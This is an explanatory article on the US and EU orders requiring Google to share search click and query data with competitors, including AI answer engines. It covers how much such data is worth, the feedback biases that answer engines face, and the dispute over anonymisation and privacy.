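The US District Court for the District of Columbia concluded in 2024 that Google's exclusive contracts had denied competitors the scale they needed. The US Department of Justice's closing slides, *Plaintiffs' Remedies Closing Argument* (2025), quote the finding that other search engines were left "at a persistent competitive disadvantage". Google's 9-to-1 lead in queries rises to 19 to 1 on phones, according to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*. But these ratios don't show how much of Google's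 quality comes from its data, since a better search engine also attracts more users.

The same court recorded evidence on the other side in its September 2025 ruling on remedies. Google trained RankEmbed, one of its newer ranking models, on a hundredth of the data used for earlier ones, and it gave better results. RankEmbed can generalize between similar queries, so it needs fewer examples of each, but it still used about a billion examples in total. The comparison suggests Google could manage with much less data, but not that a small company could manage with almost none. Because the models were of different kinds, it also doesn't show how much RankEmbed would improve with more data.

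Google's attempts to price the data show how uncertain its value is. For its first European data offer, the company tried several methods, based on a buyer's revenue, the number of queries, or the price of similar products. PPC Land, citing the European Commission's decision, reports that the highest estimates were between $20 billion and $25 billion. Google settled on a price between €1.6 million and €9.9 million for three months of European data.

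Only one company has bought a license to Google's search data since the offer opened in March 2024, and it took only a small sample. To protect privacy, Google had removed every query that fewer than 30 signed-in users had typed in the same words. The remaining data covered 60% to 70% of all searches but less than a tenth of the distinct queries. The lack of buyers suggests that data on popular queries is worth little by itself, although this data was also less useful because it was 4.5 months old on average and combined many users' clicks into totals.

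### Why rare queries need the most data

Without Google's logs, a small search engine can still learn that people who type "Facebook" want facebook.com, but it has difficulty with unusual queries. Aurélien Mähl, who works on public policy at the search company DuckDuckGo, gives the Facebook example in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026). He also cites data from the US trial covering 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Bing over seven days. Of these phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4% only on Bing.

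DuckDuckGo hopes to receive Google's data, so it has an interest in making the gap look large. The count also treats a phrase typed once the same as one typed a million times, so the 93% isn't a share of searches. Rare queries are still a large part of what people type. About 15% of the queries Google receives each day are new to it, and over 13 months, 80% to 90% of distinct queries are each entered by only one user.

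Some simple statistics show where extra data helps. Suppose 30% of people who search for something click a certain result, and a large engine gets nine times as many searches as a small one. The 95% margin of error in each engine's estimate is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ number of searches)

| Searches on the large and small engine | Margin on the large engine | Margin on the small engine |
|---|---|---|
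| 90,000 and 10,000 | ±0.3 points | ±0.9 points |
| 900 and 100 | ±3.0 points | ±9.0 points |
| 90 and 10 | ±9.5 points | ±28.4 points |

If another result gets clicks from 25% of people, both engines can identify the more popular result when the query is common. If the large engine gets 900 searches for the query and the small one gets 100, only the large engine can. At 90 and 10 searches, neither can, and the large engine has to use evidence from similar queries, which it also has more of.

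Desfontaines, in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, describes searching for "grand prix". After almost two seconds without clicking a result, he typed "grand prix attack", a chess opening. He spent 1.5 seconds on a chess.com page and 37.8 seconds on a Reddit discussion before leaving for a chess video. Even this one session shows that "grand prix" doesn't always mean motor racing, and that a page from a well-known chess site was less useful to him than a discussion and a video. If an answer engine had replied with a paragraph about Formula 1, he might have corrected it, but the engine would have received no feedback on those three pages.

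The Commission argues that this gap affects answer engines too. In its view, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's chatbot have innovative language models, but Google's chatbots are better at finding web pages because of the data from Google Search. Click data may explain only part of that lead, because the Commission also notes that nearly all websites allow Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index, while many large sites block most others.

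### An engine that sees only its own answers

An answer engine can also learn from its own users, but they react only to the answers it gives them. Suppose 80% of travelers would be happy with a recommendation for the Station Hotel and 70% with one for the Lakeside. The engine recommends each hotel to ten people. By chance, five are happy with the Station and seven with the Lakeside.

If the engine now recommends the hotel with the higher score, it will choose the Lakeside every time. The Lakeside's score will settle near 70%, while the Station's will stay at 50% because nobody sees it again. An answer that 80% of people like gets five or fewer likes out of ten only about 3% of the time, but an engine that answers millions of questions will often underrate good answers this way.

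A results page offered some protection because it displayed several choices at once. The Station Hotel could be third on the list and still attract clicks from people who skipped the first two, but it has no such chance when an answer recommends only one hotel and picks another.

The engine's mistakes also become harder to notice as it improves. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, 60 of them obviously and 40 in ways few users would spot. One in ten users who get an obvious error complains, compared with one in a hundred who get a subtle one. The engine then receives 6 + 0.4 = 6.4 complaints per 1,000 answers. If training removes all the obvious errors, complaints fall by 94%, to 0.4, but errors fall by only 60%. An engineer who judged the engine by complaints would greatly overestimate its improvement.

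Dissatisfied users also disappear from the data when they leave. If an engine has 800 casual users, 80% of them satisfied, and 200 specialists, 30% of them satisfied, overall satisfaction is 70%. If half the specialists leave, satisfaction rises to 74% (670 of the remaining 900 users), although no answer has changed. Training on the remaining users' feedback then gives casual users more weight, which may drive away more specialists.

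Users who stay but opt out of training have a similar effect. A lawyer with confidential questions may be more likely to opt out than someone looking for a recipe, so the engine would learn less about legal questions. Engineers could give extra weight to feedback from the remaining specialists, as they do with clicks on results that few people see. But this works only if the specialists who remain resemble those who left, and those who found the engine least useful probably left first.

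### Varying answers on purpose

The standard remedy is exploration, which means deliberately giving some users an answer other than the one the engine rates highest. The engine also records how likely it was to give each answer, so engineers can use inverse propensity weighting to estimate how a different system would have done:

estimated approval = (1/n) × Σ (approval × new system's probability of giving this answer ÷ current system's probability)

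Approval is 1 if the user liked the answer and 0 if not, and the sum runs over all n answers. Suppose the engine recommends the Station Hotel in a random 5% of 10,000 answers, and 400 of those 500 users like the answer. For a system that always recommends the Station, the estimate is (400 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 10,000 = 80%, so the engine can now correct its early mistake.

This works best when the engine varies one small choice, such as which hotel page the language model reads. Varying the whole text is much harder because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has 200 tokens and each has a 90% chance, that exact answer has less than a one in a billion chance. Two systems will almost never write the same text, so the log contains little direct evidence about what the new system would write.

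Exploration also gives some people worse answers, and losing clicks increases their number. If only 50% of travelers liked the Station, compared with 70% for the Lakeside, showing the Station to 500 people would leave about 100 more of them dissatisfied. That assumes the engine gets feedback from all 500. If only one user in 50 reacts in a way the engine can interpret, it needs to show the hotel to 25,000 people to get 500 reactions, and about 5,000 more people get a recommendation they dislike.

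Some answers shouldn't be varied at all. An engine shouldn't pick a drug dose at random to collect feedback, for example. Engineers can limit exploration to answers that pass a factual check, but the engine then learns nothing about good answers that the check wrongly rejects. Exploration is also slow for rare questions. If one person a year asks a question and the engine explores 5% of the time, it will take 20 years, on average, to try an alternative.

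### The US order

A company with too few users to learn this way could use another company's logs. In September 2025, the US court ordered Google to share parts of its search index and data on user interactions with "qualified competitors", but not its advertising data. The final judgment lasts six years and also covers features such as query corrections, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six-year search remedies*. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comparing the EU DMA to the Search-Query Data-Sharing Remedy* describes the US duty as narrower than the European one, partly because the court capped it and tied it to harm the government had proved.

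The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, but in May Google did not yet have to hand over any data (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). A five-member technical committee had yet to set the license terms and privacy safeguards, and nobody had settled which companies would qualify. Google has since told the court that measures the government proposed go beyond the ruling (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

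Google has also appealed. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, it asked to pause data sharing during the appeal, arguing that sharing the data would put Americans' privacy at risk and discourage competitors from building their own products. The government has filed a cross-appeal, which the *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026) supports.

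Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. On October 21, the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) still listed the argument as unscheduled.

### The European order

The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymized data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with other search engines. On July 16, 2026, the Commission specified how Google must do this. AI chatbots with web search can apply for the data. Google had tried to exclude chatbots, arguing that they were virtual assistants, but the Commission replied that their search components find and rank web pages just as a search engine's do.

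Applicants need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. They must also have offered search there for two years or, if they are newer, have raised more than €50 million. ChatGPT has 159.1 million monthly EU users, so it would easily meet the first requirement. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* warns that a promising new company with little money might not qualify.

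| Data from Google Search | What competitors receive |
|---|---|
| Clicks | Their order, how long they lasted, and whether the user returned to the results |
| Dwell time and hovering | Time ranges instead of exact durations |
| Scrolling, swiping and expanding | Included |
| Position of each result | Included |
| Reworded searches | Up to three linked queries, under certain conditions |
| AI Overviews | Included |
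| AI Mode | Only the first query of each session |
| Gemini | Left for later talks |

Recipients can use the data to improve ranking, retrieval, spelling suggestions and the choice of pages to crawl. A chatbot company can use it to train the retriever that finds pages for an answer, but not the general-purpose language model that writes the answer. The European Commission also bans using the data for advertising or for systematically copying Google's results.

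Even without that ban, the data would contain little about how to write a good answer, because the limit on AI Mode excludes follow-ups. Suppose someone asks AI Mode for hotels near a conference, gets results for last year's venue, and types "No, this year it's at the congress center." Competitors may see the first request, but they won't see the correction or whether the user thanked the system, asked for prices or repeated the question.

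Google keeps those follow-ups as well as its clicks. OpenAI collects follow-ups from ChatGPT's own users but few clicks, since only about one session in twenty leads to an outside site. A small search company has few of either, and the European order can help it only with clicks.

The filters also remove many of the longer questions people ask answer engines. Google must delete any query longer than 95% of distinct queries in the same language. In English, the limit is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters. "Which hotels within walking distance of the SIGIR venue have step-free entrances?" has 81, so competitors wouldn't receive it. Google also deletes a query if any word or name in it appeared in the searches of fewer than about 50 signed-in users. The word "SIGIR" might be rare enough to get this query deleted even if it were shorter.

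Desfontaines's chess search would fare better because Google can link two searches when the second contains all the words of the first in the same order. "Grand prix attack" contains "grand prix", so if both queries passed the other filters, competitors could still learn that some people who type "grand prix" are interested in chess.

The clicks will be at least seven days old, so they can't help with breaking news. They are also reactions to results that Google chose. Competitors will know each result's position, which helps them correct for position bias, but they can't run experiments on Google's results page or learn about web pages Google never displayed.

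### The dispute over privacy

Google mainly objects that the data could expose what individuals searched for. The company said it had re-identified people in under two hours using the Commission's April draft. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* calls that plausible given earlier research. In 2006, AOL released search logs with names replaced by numbers, and journalists identified some users by reading each person's searches together.

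The Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers over at least two months and had picked out the worst cases. Google hadn't shown that an attacker could find a chosen person, identify people at random with much success, or identify large numbers of them. Its team also worked without the restrictions that will apply to recipients, who must keep the data separate from their other records, log every access, delete the data after 13 months and not try to identify anyone.

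The Commission's experts ran their own test, using a language model to guess which searches came from the same person. They examined the five most sensitive of the 30,000 groups it suggested, and none directly revealed who the person was. When they tried to match queries on related topics within a pool of 1,000, the success rate was as low as 10%. But Google found that their report had understated the success rate for very similar queries in a pool of 5,000, which was about 50%, not 20%. The Commission considers linking similar queries less serious because a profile of someone comes from linking unrelated searches, as in the AOL case.

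The two sides tested different things. Google's examples are evidence that some people could be identified, while the Commission's results suggest that identifying many people would be difficult. Even a small chance of exposure could matter a lot to someone who had searched for a medical condition. Desfontaines, who helped design the Commission's method and once led Google's anonymization consulting team, says most of Google's findings were within the level of risk the Commission accepts. Others weren't, and the Commission tightened its rules so that each searcher now has to share a language, location and device type with at least 999 others, up from 49 in the draft.

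Google also argues that anonymization must be complete before the data leaves the company, because a contract can't protect someone who is still identifiable. The Commission says contracts and audits can reduce the risk that remains after filtering. It also says the law protects only the person searching, not everyone whose name appears in a search. Wolters Kluwer's analyst disagrees with that interpretation and points out that a query made entirely of common words can pass the filters even if only one person has ever combined them that way.

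But a query that only one person wrote doesn't necessarily identify that person. Tech Policy Press' *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data* gives the example of a question that millions of people could have written: whether Kellogg's or General Mills products contain genetically modified ingredients.

Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. The Commission found that this could change a query's meaning. For example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", which Google's method scored as 97% similar. Google's original filter removed 90% to 100% of distinct queries, whereas the Commission's filter for rare words and names removes 10% to 20%.

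### Where the European order stands

Google has begun to comply while challenging the order in court. It says it will offer applicants license agreements from September 17, 2026 and data samples from November 16. The samples include 1,000 rows of real data for free, up to 10 million artificial queries for a fee, and 5% of the full dataset for companies that have passed an audit. Google has until January 2027 to finalize its prices, and sharing should begin that month.

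On September 29, Google asked an EU court in Luxembourg to overturn the order, arguing that it lacked adequate safeguards and users' consent (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) that the company also asked the court to suspend the order while the case continues. A suspension could delay the data sharing well beyond January.

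The limit on what Google can charge may give it another reason to delay. The Commission caps the price at the cost of sharing the data plus a modest return, except in special cases. Wolters Kluwer's analyst argues that Google will therefore earn little from licensing and has more to gain by delivering the data late or making it less useful. The order gives competitors no temporary access while they and Google argue about the price.

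Mähl worries that outside auditors will check the companies that receive the data, but not the costs and filters that Google reports. The Commission may audit the costs itself. Google must tell recipients every quarter what share of queries each filter removed, which would help them notice if the filters began to remove more.
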